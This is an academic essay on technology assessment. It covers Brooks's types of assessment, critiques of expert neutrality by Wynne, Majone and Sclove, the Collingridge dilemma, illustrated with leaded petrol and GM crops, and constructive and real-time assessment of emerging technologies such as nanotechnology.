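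A generic technology assessment covers a whole class of technologies, such as supersonic airliners, without a particular site. Brooks thought this worked well for medical treatments, because doctors give the same drug to many similar patients and everyone knows what counts as part of the treatment. Generic assessment is harder for "inherently safe" nuclear reactors, because their safety depends on managers, regulators and waste storage, and an accident in one country can turn the public against reactors everywhere. Supersonic airliners resemble reactors more than drugs, since they depend on noise rules and flight routes that governments could change. People usually mean generic assessment when they speak of TA, but Brooks observed that only a small proportion of the reports by OTA and similar agencies were generic.

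Problem assessment starts with a need. Brooks suggested that the government could have asked how to meet future demand for air transport, instead of whether to build a supersonic transport (SST). The assessors would then have compared several kinds of aircraft and improvements in air traffic control. He thought it might be even more sensible to define the problem as moving people and goods, which would include ground transport and so compare the SST with fast trains. Whoever defines the problem therefore decides which alternatives the SST is compared with, before anyone measures any effects.

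Policy assessment is similar but gives more attention to measures that need no new technology. In Brooks's example, an electric utility could build another power station or use prices to persuade customers to use less power at peak times. An airport could likewise charge airlines more to land at busy hours before building another runway. Brooks thought policy assessment treated technical and non-technical solutions more evenly than generic and problem assessment did, and he preferred it in that respect.

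His last type is the "global problématique", a cluster of linked problems that affects the whole world and that governments can't solve one at a time. The effect of aircraft exhaust on the climate would belong here, together with energy use, trade and the growth of poorer countries. In the 1970s several groups tried to represent such clusters in computer models of the world. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which Eastern and Western countries founded in Austria in 1972, modelled energy and agriculture. Brooks pointed out that a model contains no information beyond its data and assumptions, but he valued models because they can include more variables than a person can keep track of.

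Brooks acknowledged that the five types blend into one another, but they explain why two competent assessments of "the SST" could reach different conclusions without either being wrong. The types also differ in what a reader can do with the result, since a minister can approve or reject a project but nobody has the authority to decide a global problématique.

### When the proponent writes the assessment

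In 1994 Brooks wrote that, with environmental impact statements, the official who made the decision was "often a proponent of the project". His 1969 panel had found the same weakness in promoters' own estimates.

Brooks thought Congress had made matters worse by passing a law that gave almost no guidance on comparing short-term with long-term effects, money with things that have no price, or winners with losers. Opponents who went to court most often argued that the agency had left something out, so the safest course for an agency was to include everything. In the United Nations University chapter, he wrote that many statements became "catalogues of every conceivable effect", with hardly any indication of which ones mattered.

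An SST's sponsor could thus describe the sonic boom, the airport noise and the drainage of the car park at equal length, satisfy a judge, and then build the aircraft as planned. Brooks did not say how many statements had this fault, but his explanation is persuasive because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. The agency wants to avoid losing a lawsuit, and its critics use the legal argument most likely to succeed.

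Brooks also saw abuse on the other side, where groups that disliked a project for unrelated reasons could use the public comment period to delay it. He admitted that whether a group was raising a real concern or merely obstructing depended on the values of the person judging it.

Sidney Galler of the Commerce Department had told the 1976 hearings that the statements also came too late. His department wrote about twelve a year and had reviewed thousands from other agencies. In most cases, he said, the agency had committed large sums before it began writing, so the statement had little influence on the decision. He still credited the law with making officials think ahead about secondary effects. Lateness and self-interest are separate faults, so starting earlier would not make a sponsor impartial, and an independent author would still have little influence if the contracts were already signed.

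Kash doubted that the obvious remedy, hiring outsiders, was enough. He told the Office of Technology Assessment that most organisations that did assessments depended on money from companies or from agencies that promoted or regulated the technology. Critics could challenge their research because of this funding, however good the research was.

Ford tried to meet this objection. Its executives had little credibility in congressional hearings on car emissions, partly because the company had so much at stake. Ford therefore gave the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at the California Institute of Technology $500,000 to assess alternatives to the conventional car engine, and took no part in the work. Compton said the company had difficulty with a few of the conclusions, which is some evidence of the study's independence. But the laboratory's team did not try to include the views of the groups a new engine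 would affect.

Monsanto went further, holding symposia in four cities on its assessment of a new plastic drinks container and publishing the issues that participants raised as part of the record. Other company witnesses described nothing comparable. Ford did not invite the public into its internal assessments, and several firms kept results confidential for commercial reasons.

Brown asked Compton whether return on capital would always decide what Ford did. Compton replied that corporate responsibility and customer loyalty also mattered. He thought firms might give more weight to effects on others if they had some assurance that their competitors would do the same. Brooks's panel had made the same point about a chemical plant that treats its waste. A company has little reason to accept a cost that its rivals avoid, even after an honest assessment.

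### Screening options and the cost of refusal

Brooks thought OTA had handled these problems better because it did not promote the technologies it studied. But he was not a detached judge of OTA. According to an OTA report by Glennan, Hederman and colleagues, he had chaired the Office's panel on the health of American science and engineering.

Brooks defended OTA's lists of policy options as a way to screen out indefensible choices, but did not expect them to identify the best one. On the SST, for instance, analysts might discard a plan that relied on passengers paying fares that no survey supported, while keeping both a smaller programme and cancellation as options.

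This is more modest than forecasting every consequence, and easier to achieve. It also gives the assessors some power over the decision, since members of Congress may never seriously consider an option that the assessors have removed. That matters more when they remove an option because it costs too much than when they remove one that is impossible to build, because rejecting an option over its cost involves a judgement about what is worth paying for.

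Brooks also warned against assuming that rejecting a technology is safe. He wrote that suppressing a technology or regulating it too cautiously was "just as likely" to have unforeseen bad effects as introducing it. He cited the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1975 article *On the Hidden Costs of Saying No*. In 1970 Brooks had already warned that self-interested decision makers might pass over useful technologies.

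Brooks offered no evidence that the two risks are equal, and it would be very hard to count the side effects of technologies that nobody built. But assessors need only the weaker claim that when a government refuses a technology, people go on using something else, which also has effects. If health officials had rejected DDT at the start, they would have avoided the ecological damage but lost an effective way to kill the lice that carry typhus. An assessment of a ban should therefore include the consequences of doing without the technology.

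In the second part of the chapter, the United Nations University's *Stakeholder participation in technology assessment*, Brooks still argued that leaving technology to the market would be worse than regulating it, whatever the faults of existing rules. New standards had changed the pace and direction of innovation in the chemical and drug industries, but they had also prompted research that led to further inventions.

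### From forecasting to social learning

Brooks drew his broadest conclusion from global problems. He wrote that no single report, decision or country could settle how humanity would deal with them, so people would have to manage them through "social learning". By this he meant a cumulative process in which nearly everyone with a stake takes part and societies adjust as they find out more.

Brooks likewise admitted that it was difficult to prove how much OTA affected national policy. He thought any influence was gradual and came as much from defining the terms of debate as from specific recommendations. He also conceded that OTA had partly lost its original purpose of early warning, because issues had usually reached the political agenda by the time a committee requested a study. He expected this weakness to lessen as Congress and the staff came to trust each other, but Congress closed the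 Office the following year.

Brooks was cautious about participation. He wanted officials to share information while the outcome could still change, and he thought participation would be merely symbolic unless they were willing to give others a real say. But he took seriously the fear that a small, determined group could block a project that would benefit a large, unorganised majority. A majority with good political connections could also override the legitimate rights of a minority.

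Sweden had organised study groups to inform the public, France had set up consultative bodies such as its commission on computing and civil liberties, and Switzerland and Italy, among others, had held referendums or judicial hearings. Brooks thought these approaches would remove some of the uncertainty but would not end controversy. He did not say which would give citizens the most influence over an assessment itself.

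Brooks thought developing countries needed TA more than rich ones because more of their economic activity depended on the condition of the environment. A failure of foresight that lowered the quality of life in a rich country could cause an economic catastrophe in a poor one. Developing countries also had less capacity to do the work. OTA's methods were expensive and relied on a large congressional staff, which most parliaments lack. Brooks still advised governments to develop their own assessments, partly because aid donors were starting to demand environmental reviews, and a country that could carry out its own would keep more control over its priorities.

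In 1976 Brooks put the political choice after the forecast. In the 1994 chapter he wrote that policy was not "a single transaction between experts and society", and he wanted negotiation with committees and stakeholders to influence which questions the experts asked. He also said much less about probability and much more about who has to take part.

Some of his views had hardly changed. Brooks still wanted professional staff to write the assessments, with outside panels to broaden their perspective. He still believed that evidence could rule out some policies, and he rejected the critics' claim that science was largely irrelevant to the outcome. One should also not make too much of the contrast between one sentence about an ideal and a whole chapter written for a different audience. Brooks did not list the 1976 article among his references or say that he had changed his mind.

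## Can an assessment be neutral?

Brooks's 1976 ideal works only if assessors can describe a technology's effects without biasing the choice politicians then make. In 1975 Brian Wynne, a British scholar of how experts, officials and the public deal with one another, had argued in *Research Policy* that assessments were not neutral in this way. Antonsen and Nilsen interviewed him as a pioneer of the subject in *Strife of Brian* (2013).

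In the summary that Ely and colleagues give of Wynne's critique, every assessment depends on assumptions that are not technical and that assessors often leave unstated. These assumptions enter at six points, which the SST can illustrate:

- **The problem.** Officials may want to help American aircraft makers compete, or to help people travel.
- **The questions.** Researchers can ask what strength of boom breaks a window, or what strength wakes a sleeping child.
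- **The scope.** A study may stop at the aircraft's noise or go on to its exhaust in the stratosphere.
- **The options.** Analysts may compare the SST only with slower airliners, or with trains as well.
- **The methods.** A cost-benefit analyst puts a price on quiet, whereas an interviewer asks residents what losing it would mean to them.
- **The interpretation.** One reader may call a one-in-twenty chance of damage to the ozone layer small, and another may call it intolerable.

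Together these choices make up an assessment's framing. No study can begin without them, so making them is not a fault. The complaint was that assessors rarely admitted these were value judgements that someone else might reasonably make differently. A study's results can also entrench its original choices. If officials pay only for research on quieter SSTs, they will learn a lot about quieter SSTs and little about trains, and the next study will probably start from that knowledge.

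### The same facts, two verdicts

In the 1960s and 1970s some American clinics offered multiphasic screening, in which each patient went through a series of tests in one visit. The largest centres had up to 30 testing stations and handled 30,000 patients a year. The National Academy of Engineering assessed the practice in 1969. In *Technology Assessment in a Dialectic Key* (1977), a paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, Giandomenico Majone objected that the Academy's study had not made clear what screening was for. It could be simply a bundle of tests, or the basis of a different way of delivering primary care, with more emphasis on prevention. He thought that the criteria for judging screening depended on which of these was meant.

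He did not work out the two verdicts, but invented figures show how much they could differ. Suppose a centre tests 30,000 people a year at $50 each, and an ordinary examination by a doctor costs $80. Suppose also that researchers know for certain that people live equally long whether they have the tests, the examination or both.

An assessor who thinks of screening as extra tests will compare patients who have the tests and see a doctor with patients who only see a doctor. In this comparison, the centre costs an extra $1.5 million a year and does not lengthen patients' lives, so the assessor advises against it. A colleague who thinks of screening as a new kind of primary care will compare the tests with the examinations they would replace. The tests cost $1.5 million, the examinations would cost $2.4 million, and patients live just as long either way, so this assessor recommends the centre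 because it saves $900,000. Both assessors find that screening makes no difference to how long patients live, but the first uses this finding to reject the centre and the second uses it to approve the centre.

Neither assessor has made a mistake. They are answering different questions, and no further measurement would settle which one a health minister ought to ask. Someone who values time with a doctor for its own sake might accept all the figures and still prefer to pay the extra $30.

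The real evidence was much weaker than in this example. Majone quoted a reviewer who found that the early-detection studies could hardly settle whether screening worked. The Academy also blamed poor data for its failure to define alternative strategies, but Majone did not think data were the main problem. He thought the variety of options mattered more than the number, and three of the four strategies in the Academy's assessment of teaching aids differed only in funding.

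Framing can also affect the answer to a simple question, such as whether a machine works. Majone distinguished a technology's effectiveness (its performance under controlled conditions) from its efficiency (its performance in full-scale use). In the 1920s a Hungarian factory imported a machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs and failed for a year to make a single flawless bulb with it, while an identical machine was working well in Germany. An assessor who tested only the German machine would have correctly reported that it worked, but the report would have misled the Hungarians. Assessors can correct this mistake with better information because it is an assumption about circumstances and not a value judgement, but they cannot resolve the choice between the two views of screening that way.

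### Assessment as organised argument

Majone thought that objectivity came from institutions in which people criticise one another and check one another's results, an idea he took from the philosopher Karl Popper, so he did not propose to look for more impartial assessors. Even a scrupulously detached expert could share the assumptions of a whole profession. Peer review was a weak safeguard because specialists judge each other's work by rules they all accept. On the largest projects, the manufacturer might already employ most of the specialists, leaving few independent ones to consult.

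Majone therefore wanted assessment to be "dialectic" in the ancient Greek sense, with systematic criticism of assumptions, arguments and conclusions at every stage. When choosing options, assessors should make a serious effort to improve an unconventional approach and work out the conditions under which it might succeed. He thought this extra help was fair because practitioners of established approaches have largely set the standards of evidence, which gives those approaches an advantage. When experts disagreed about the evidence, he wanted assessors to test it with methods closer to a court's than to a mathematician's, and he mentioned "science courts" as one possible mechanism.

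Cancer research was one of Majone's examples. Evidence was growing that most human cancers had environmental causes, yet the US National Cancer Institute gave research on those causes a low priority. None of the three members of the President's Cancer Panel, or of the twenty or so members of the Institute's 1975 advisory board, appeared to have significant qualifications in epidemiology or preventive medicine. The people in charge had mostly trained in surgery, biochemistry, radiology and virology. Under Majone's approach, someone would have had to make the best case for prevention before the board allocated the money.

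The idea had American precedents. Louis Mayo, who taught law at George Washington University, had already linked the adversarial system to technology assessment in *Scientific Method, Adversarial System and Technology Assessment*, a paper first given in August 1969. Harold Green, who also taught law there, had proposed an outside opponent. Majone wanted assessors to criticise their own work as well.

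Majone thought that nuclear engineers had become so careful about risk largely because of public pressure. Where they had worked without critics, he wrote, they had produced few of the safety features by then standard in the United States, such as containment shells around pressurised-water reactors. This is plausible, but he did not compare countries in any detail to support it. An obvious weakness of his approach is that an adversarial procedure favours whoever can pay for the best advocates. The people under the flight path, whom Brooks's 1969 panel worried about, would still need someone to speak for them. Majone did not claim to have solved this, and he listed effective citizen participation and the design of science courts among the main problems the field still faced.

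### Which values did OTA use?

Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, made a similar argument about OTA. Richard Sclove founded the Loka Institute, which campaigns to make research answer to democratic priorities. He accepted that OTA's reports were rigorous and that its review process kept them non-partisan. But an office can treat two parties fairly and still rely on values that both parties share. According to Sclove, OTA's analysts routinely judged technologies by:

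- technical effectiveness, efficiency and convenience;
- labour productivity, employment and economic growth;
- health, safety and environmental protection;
- national security.

Most people would consider these worthwhile, but they are still preferences, and some scholars dispute the value of convenience or growth. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, a shorter article published the same year in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Sclove asked why assessors should routinely consider growth and productivity but not work satisfaction, parenting, or companies' power over workers and local communities.

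Sclove most wanted to add democracy to the values that assessors consider. In the late nineteenth century, sewage in the drinking water caused typhoid epidemics in American cities, so state governments appointed regional authorities to manage water and sewage. Public health improved dramatically, but towns lost control over decisions that their residents had been able to influence. Sclove argued that other technical and institutional arrangements available at the time would have protected health without this loss. An assessor who counted only typhoid cases would have called the new authorities a complete success and would have had no reason to look for those alternatives.

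Sclove thought OTA's analysts missed such effects because their values were so common in Washington that nobody recognised them as values. Inviting more interest groups would not necessarily help. He imagined a committee assessing window screens, private cars, home air conditioning and suburban streets without sidewalks. The consumer representative would ask about cost and safety, the union about wages, the environmentalist about pollution and the estate agents about zoning. None would be likely to ask whether neighbours would stop talking to one another.

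Sclove accused OTA of not telling readers about its values and of choosing those values arbitrarily. The first accusation is more convincing. Sclove himself acknowledged that some of OTA's weaknesses came from the way Congress framed its requests, and an office that serves elected legislators has some reason to concentrate on what most of them care about, so "arbitrarily" seems too strong. But this doesn't excuse leaving readers to think that the list of concerns was complete. Sclove mostly described OTA's output in general terms, though he gave a count for a related complaint, that only one of the 41 studies and reports OTA published in 1994 dealt reasonably fully with how several kinds of technology interact.

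Critics have made the same point about later work. Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) argued in *Making the invisible visible* that the value commitments within technology assessment often remain hidden, even though its purpose is to produce evaluative judgements.

### The reply from Brooks and Laudan

Brooks conceded much of this. He wrote in the United Nations University chapter that political and cultural biases, often mixed with self-interest, "can never be completely expunged" from scientific advice on policy. He also agreed that analysts should pay attention to who gains and who loses. But he rejected the view that technical debates are nothing but power struggles in which each side uses science as a weapon.

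His answer came from the philosopher of science Larry Laudan. When a field is young and uncertain, social and political pressures have plenty of room to influence what its experts conclude. As evidence accumulates and the field matures, there are fewer conclusions that anyone can defend, whatever they would like to be true. (Brooks's wording at one point reverses this relation, apparently by a slip, but his next sentence makes the meaning clear.)

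Air pollution in Los Angeles illustrates this. In the early 1950s scientists first showed that sunlight acting on car exhaust was the main cause of the city's smog. Before then, an assessor could have left exhaust out of a study of cars without obvious dishonesty. Afterwards, leaving it out would have been indefensible, whether a car maker or a campaign group had paid for the study. Similarly, OTA's analysts did not have to be free of values to reach their finding against polygraph tests for employees.

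This is why Brooks thought that imperfect advisers could still rule out bad options. A firm that wants a rival's design to fail may be the first to find a real flaw in it. Despite his talk of argument and advocacy, Majone too thought that analysts should look mainly for constraints, the limits that put some goals out of reach. For example, the second law of thermodynamics makes a perfectly efficient engine impossible.

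Brooks's critics also need him to be right that evidence is more than a weapon. Sclove's history of the water authorities depends on evidence that typhoid declined and that power moved away from the towns. If that evidence were only a weapon, readers would have no reason to believe Sclove over the authorities' defenders.

Still, the reply has limits. In the screening example, the assessors reached opposite verdicts even with perfect knowledge of costs and survival. Good evidence would stop either assessor from claiming that the tests lengthen lives, but it would not settle whether to compare the tests with a doctor's examination or with no tests at all. Assessors can also rule out only the options that someone has listed. And many of them study new technologies, where, by Laudan's own argument, politics has the most room to influence the experts. Some questions may never mature. The physicist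 Alvin Weinberg called these "trans-scientific", meaning questions that people can state in technical terms but scientists cannot answer. Majone thought that every technology assessment included some.

### How much bias, and does admitting it help?

People who argue about neutrality often confuse three claims: that no assessment is value-free, that all assessments are equally biased, and that disclosing the values is enough.

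The arguments support the claim that no assessment is value-free, because somebody has to choose the problem and the criteria, and the facts do not determine those choices. Brooks could accept this without giving up his defence of evidence. The claim is modest, since a report can reflect its authors' values without containing a false statement or favouring a political party, and people with very different values can agree that a centre charges $50 a patient.

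Some assessments can still be more biased than others. Wynne's six points show that every study has a framing, but not that every framing distorts the results to the same degree. An assessor who invents evidence of longer lives has done something worse than one who considers only extra tests, and both have told the minister less than an assessor who makes both comparisons. Majone's proposal would be pointless if bias were always equal, because criticism could not reduce it. None of these writers offered a scale for measuring bias, but readers can make some rough checks, such as changing the comparison to see whether the verdict changes, or asking opponents whether the report presents their case fairly.

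Disclosing an assessment's framing assumptions at least gives critics something definite to challenge. Millstone (2022), in *Technology Assessment Policies*, argues for making these assumptions explicit. He criticises circular models of policymaking, in which everything influences everything else, because they give officials no obvious place to start.

But disclosure is not enough, because assessors cannot disclose assumptions they have not noticed. Sclove himself explained OTA's silence by saying that its analysts did not see their values as values. Majone's criticism of peer review suggests that colleagues from the same profession would not notice them either. Sclove also complained that the choice of values was arbitrary, and even complete disclosure would not change that. He recommended that assessors say which values they were using and why, but he did not test whether this information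 changed how readers judged technologies.

Full disclosure may also be of little use to the decision-maker. The assessor who rejected the screening centre could truthfully write, "We treat screening as an addition to ordinary care." The minister would know the assumption but not that the verdict depended on it, and could not work that out without knowing that a doctor's examination costs $80. Ely and colleagues would have the assessor report both verdicts, each with the assumption behind it.

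## Can an assessment come early enough to matter?

A minister who receives two conclusions, each with the assumption behind it, can use them only while the decision is still open. Many environmental impact statements came too late for that, and OTA had partly lost its early-warning purpose. Assessments could start sooner, but the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology's effects are hard to predict early in its development.

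### The dilemma of control

Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects (Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Someone has to know that the technology has or will have those effects, and someone has to be able to change it. The two rarely hold at the same time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

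His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted what cars would do to the air, oil reserves or social life. By 1980 these effects were obvious and cars were very hard to change. Brooks's 1969 panel had used the same example.

Nobody in 1908 could have anticipated lead in petrol either, but people soon learned of the danger. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* describes severe lead poisoning and violent insanity among workers who made leaded petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey in 1924. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that conditions would gradually grow worse. According to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the United States nevertheless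 chose leaded petrol as its main motor fuel in 1925.

Better measurements came half a century later. Sutton describes in a *Chemistry World* history of leaded petrol how the researcher Needleman collected milk teeth from thousands of children. Children living amid heavy city traffic had up to five times as much lead as children in leafy suburbs, and children with more lead exposure scored on average four points lower on IQ tests. When Needleman's results began to appear in 1979, the Lead Industries Association asked Congress to abandon or delay legislation on leaded petrol.

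Henderson's warning came when leaded petrol was new and only a few years of investment depended on it. A defender of Collingridge could reply that it was a warning and not a measurement, but for a time people knew enough to be worried and could still have chosen differently. An assessor who accepts the dilemma as a law might not look for such a period.

### Why technologies become hard to change

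Collingridge's main explanation was entrenchment. People adapt other technologies to a successful one, so changing it means changing them too. Replacing the petrol engine affects refineries, filling stations and repair shops as well as cars. Entrenchment is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that groups form around a technology, have an interest in keeping it, and obstruct efforts to control it.

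Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe several further obstacles that Collingridge identified and later writers have mostly neglected. Competition can narrow choices, because rival firms or countries concentrate on improving the same design and stop exploring others. Experts can become dogmatic about a technology they work on, especially when the organisations that commission their advice also promote the technology. A few experts may dominate a field. In the 1930s, for example, the leading authority on environmental lead was the scientist Kehoe, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

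A technology's size also affects how easily mistakes can be corrected. Collingridge studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, prefabricated tower blocks and the US space shuttle. These projects took a long time to build, came in large units, needed a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure. These features may make a technology cheaper to run once it works, but they also make mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

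Planners can add to the problem through what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Suppose an electricity company fears shortages and builds enough large power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand. Customers use more power because it is plentiful, so the forecast appears to have been right. The company then makes another generous forecast, and investment in efficiency or smaller stations continues to look risky.

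Genetically modified (GM) crops spread widely before anyone assessed them as a whole. *Technology Assessment 2.0* (Lin, 2011) reports that by 2008, GM varieties covered most of the US land planted with several major crops, including 80 percent for corn and 92 percent for soybeans. Yet only about a quarter of the public favoured GM ingredients in food. The federal framework of 1986 divided oversight among three agencies and did not require them to analyse each organism's health and environmental effects comprehensively, or to consider whether GM crops were desirable for society overall.

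Because of this history, a government that now wanted a different kind of agriculture would have to persuade farmers, seed companies and food manufacturers to change together, though the history does not establish that GM crops are harmful. Lin concluded that better assessment would not be enough without public involvement and stronger powers. He suggested national referendums on technologies, and bonds that developers would have to post when effects were uncertain. A bond would give a developer a financial reason to look for harm early, but officials would still have to decide its size.

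### Making mistakes cheaper to correct

Collingridge did not think that better forecasting would solve the dilemma. Following Karl Popper, he held that people can never show a decision to be right and can only look for errors in it. The usual way to choose under risk is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Collingridge thought this was impossible for a new technology, because nobody could even list the outcomes.

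He therefore advised people to make "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones that are easy to correct. If such a decision is wrong, people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and the damage is small and easy to undo. Collingridge treated this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. He admitted that all three were usually expensive.

To take an invented example, an electricity company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts. It can build one large station for $2 billion, or ten 100-megawatt stations for $250 million each. The small stations cost more per megawatt, and $500 million more in total if demand grows as expected, but they let the company change its plans. If demand grows by only 300 megawatts, it can stop after three small stations, having spent $750 million instead of $2 billion.

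Croy objected that judging whether this is worth paying for requires a forecast. In the example, the small stations save $1.25 billion if demand disappoints and cost $500 million more if it doesn't. If those are the only two possible outcomes and the company wants the lowest average cost, the small stations are the better choice only when the chance of disappointing demand is above about 29 percent. The calculation is even harder for a genuinely new technology. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it.

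Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. This is partly right, because a planner needs no forecast to see that three small stations are more useful than a third of a large one. But the planner still has to decide whether to spend the extra $500 million, and Croy has the better argument on that point. Some goals, such as finding a treatment for AIDS, may also be so urgent that a faster, less flexible approach is reasonable.

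Croy proposed that developers always include some corrigible options among the alternatives they pursue, and he thought the case for caution grew stronger once experience had revealed serious dangers. He also pointed out that novelty comes in degrees. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of a petrol car in 1908. Assessors therefore need some ability to predict, but much less than Brooks's 1976 ideal required. A rough estimate of the chance that a forecast is wrong can be enough to justify paying for flexibility.

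Collingridge also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology was in use and competing interest groups to share power, each with a veto. As Genus and Stirling point out, he did not explain how to identify the affected groups in advance or how to give them real influence. A veto would protect people under an SST's flight path, but it would also allow the obstruction by small groups that Brooks feared.

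### Why warnings go unheeded

Leaded petrol suggests that even a correct, early warning may achieve little. *Back to the Roots* (Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025) republished in English a 1994 essay on this problem by Gotthard Bechmann, a German theorist of TA. Bechmann asked in his title whether early warning was TA's Achilles' heel and gave several reasons for thinking so.

He distinguished recognising a problem, which research can help with, from accepting that someone must act on it before the evidence is certain, which is a political judgement. Like Brooks's panel, he noted that promoters supply the data on benefits, which leaves assessors to search for unintended side effects.

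A warning is also hard to vindicate unless officials ignore it and the harm occurs, by which time the warning has prevented nothing. If they heed it and no harm follows, nobody can establish that harm would have occurred. Had the United States rejected leaded petrol in 1925, manufacturers could have called Henderson an alarmist for decades, and Needleman would have had no exposed children to study. Officials who ban something early may therefore suffer politically without ever being able to prove that the ban was worthwhile.

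Drawing on a 1979 article by Knut Borchardt, Bechmann also argued that forecasting is easy when little is changing, but people mostly want forecasts in turbulent times, when past experience is a poor guide. A strict scientific prediction would require laws that implied the outcome, and Bechmann thought assessors rarely had such laws for the relation between technology and society. The further ahead assessors looked, the more likely it was that unforeseen effects would outweigh the ones they had identified.

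He still saw a use for forecasts. Assessors could estimate a likely range of developments and identify danger points within it. They could also make forecasts conditional, stating what would happen if certain trends continued or certain people acted. Conditional forecasts let others see and dispute the assumptions behind a decision, provided the assessor states the conditions clearly. This standard is reasonable, although a range wide enough to be safe may be too wide to persuade anyone to act. Bechmann recalled the oracle at Delphi, which told King Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if he crossed the river Halys, and Croesus destroyed his own empire by crossing it.

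### Taking assessment into the design

Constructive TA is an attempt to bring views of a technology's effects into its design while engineers can still change it. It developed in the Netherlands during the 1980s and 1990s, largely with support from the country's technology assessment office. *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) summarises Johan Schot and Arie Rip's 1997 version, which combines three activities.

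Assessors first map who has a stake in the technology and which direction its technical development has been taking. They then arrange discussions between innovators and the public, so that designers hear what people want from the technology as well as what engineers can supply. Developers also try the technology out early, under controlled conditions, to find unexpected effects and correct them. Participants can include regulators and the marketing or environmental departments of firms. Genus and Stirling add that insurers and campaign groups matter because they can give or refuse a new technology their approval.

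If aircraft makers had treated the SST in this way, the engineers would have met airlines, airport managers and residents before settling the aircraft's shape and engines. A limit on the sonic boom would have become a design requirement alongside range and fuel consumption. The engineers might then have tested a prototype over a small area, asked residents about the noise, and changed the design or the routes. Schot and Rip wanted social concerns to become "additional design criteria" like this.

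This approach avoids part of Collingridge's dilemma because participants do not have to predict everything at the start. They learn from small trials while corrections are easy to make. But a small trial will miss effects that appear only at scale, as DDT's ecological damage did. Testing one quiet prototype would reveal little about how several hundred SSTs would affect the upper atmosphere.

### Assessment alongside the research

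Constructive TA starts when there is something to design. David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, American scholars of science policy, wanted assessment to start earlier, during the research. They complained that parliamentary offices usually needed a political request before they could begin and had little contact with laboratories. The United States also paid for studies of the ethical, legal and social implications of programmes such as the Human Genome Project, but these had little connection with the research or with science policy. Guston and Sarewitz proposed real-time TA, in which social scientists work with natural scientists from the outset.

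Guston and Sarewitz used the example of nanotechnology, the design of materials at the scale of atoms. The US government was spending more than $400 million on it in fiscal year 2001 and promising sweeping benefits, while the technology entrepreneur Bill Joy warned that self-copying machines could cause disaster. Guston and Sarewitz did not think anyone had to decide in advance which of these visions was right. A city can adopt building codes and emergency plans even though it cannot predict individual hurricanes far ahead.

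Real-time TA has four components, which run at the same time:

- **Historical cases.** Researchers study how society responded to comparable innovations, such as medical implants or GM organisms.
- **Research mapping.** They use publications and interviews to find out who is working on what, in a single laboratory or in a whole field.
- **Communication and early warning.** They analyse media coverage and survey the public to track what people know, hope for and fear.
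- **Assessment and choice.** They study possible effects and bring scientists and lay people together to discuss scenarios.

One proposed use of nanotechnology was to release tiny crystals, called artificial zeolites, into polluted air to capture the pollutants. People would also breathe in the crystals. In real-time TA, assessors would look for laboratories working on the idea and find out early whether the public was worried about inhaling the crystals. They and the laboratories would write an initial scenario of the technology's effects. Scientists and lay people would then discuss the scenario and produce alternatives. The scientists would take these back to their colleagues and perhaps choose different research questions. The assessors would use interviews and diaries to record whether the research moved towards one of the alternatives.

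Guston and Sarewitz regarded it as a testable hypothesis that such discussions would lead scientists to decisions that increase desirable effects and reduce undesirable ones. But the proposed record would not be a strong test, because a laboratory that dropped airborne crystals after the discussions might have done so anyway for technical reasons. Bechmann's problem of proving that a warning worked arises here too. Comparing the laboratory with similar ones that had no social scientists would help, although scientists in different laboratories talk to one another.

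In 2002 the authors had a proposal but no results. They pointed out that anthropologists and sociologists had already worked as observers inside laboratories, and that the nanotechnology researchers they had approached at Columbia and Arizona State universities were receptive. This is some evidence that scientists would let social scientists into their laboratories, but not that they would change their research as a result.

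Guston and Sarewitz also expected practical difficulties. Nanotechnology was already too large and varied for a single assessment, so they recommended pilot projects. Lay people might not want to discuss something so abstract, since public concern usually develops after a product reaches the market. They suggested starting with subjects that resembled existing controversies and perhaps paying participants, as researchers do in clinical trials. They wanted a small share of each research programme's budget to cover the costs.

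### Who controls the direction of research?

Working closely with developers gives assessors access but may also let developers set the agenda. Genus and Stirling argue that constructive TA and the later "responsible innovation" movement, in which they include Guston and Sarewitz's work, have concentrated on relations among social scientists, scientists, funders, policymakers and firms. They say citizens have come second or even third. In the zeolite example, the lay participants would first respond to a scenario that the assessors had prepared with the laboratories. The assessors would also depend on money from the programme they were assessing. Don Kash had raised doubts about American assessments for the same reason in 1976.

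Guston and Sarewitz wanted real-time TA to give early warning of public worries that could become "showstoppers", and to avoid conflict and backlash. A laboratory could respond to such a warning by making the crystals safer or abandoning them, but it could also use the surveys to advertise the crystals more skilfully. Guston and Sarewitz would reply that participants have a real chance to alter the research, and that the assessors record whether it changes. This safeguard is sensible if the assessors can publish an embarrassing result, but the proposal does not specify who would guarantee that they can.

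A deeper objection is that changes at the laboratory bench may not affect the main choice, which is what project to pursue. Genus and Stirling warn that responsible innovation can become a way of deciding how to carry out a project that powerful institutions have already chosen. Once the government has allocated the budget, lay people and chemists might agree on a zeolite crystal that is safer to breathe without asking whether the money would do more good if it were spent on preventing the pollution.

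Defenders can answer that small technical decisions add up, and that a technology's purpose often becomes clear only while people are developing it. Guston and Sarewitz also allowed their research maps to cover whole fields, and they expected wider policy questions to emerge that assessors could turn into options for public debate. Assessors could therefore challenge the direction of research, but nothing in the method requires funders to listen. An assessor who wants to compare zeolites with cleaner factories has to reach the people in charge of the budget before they divide it up.

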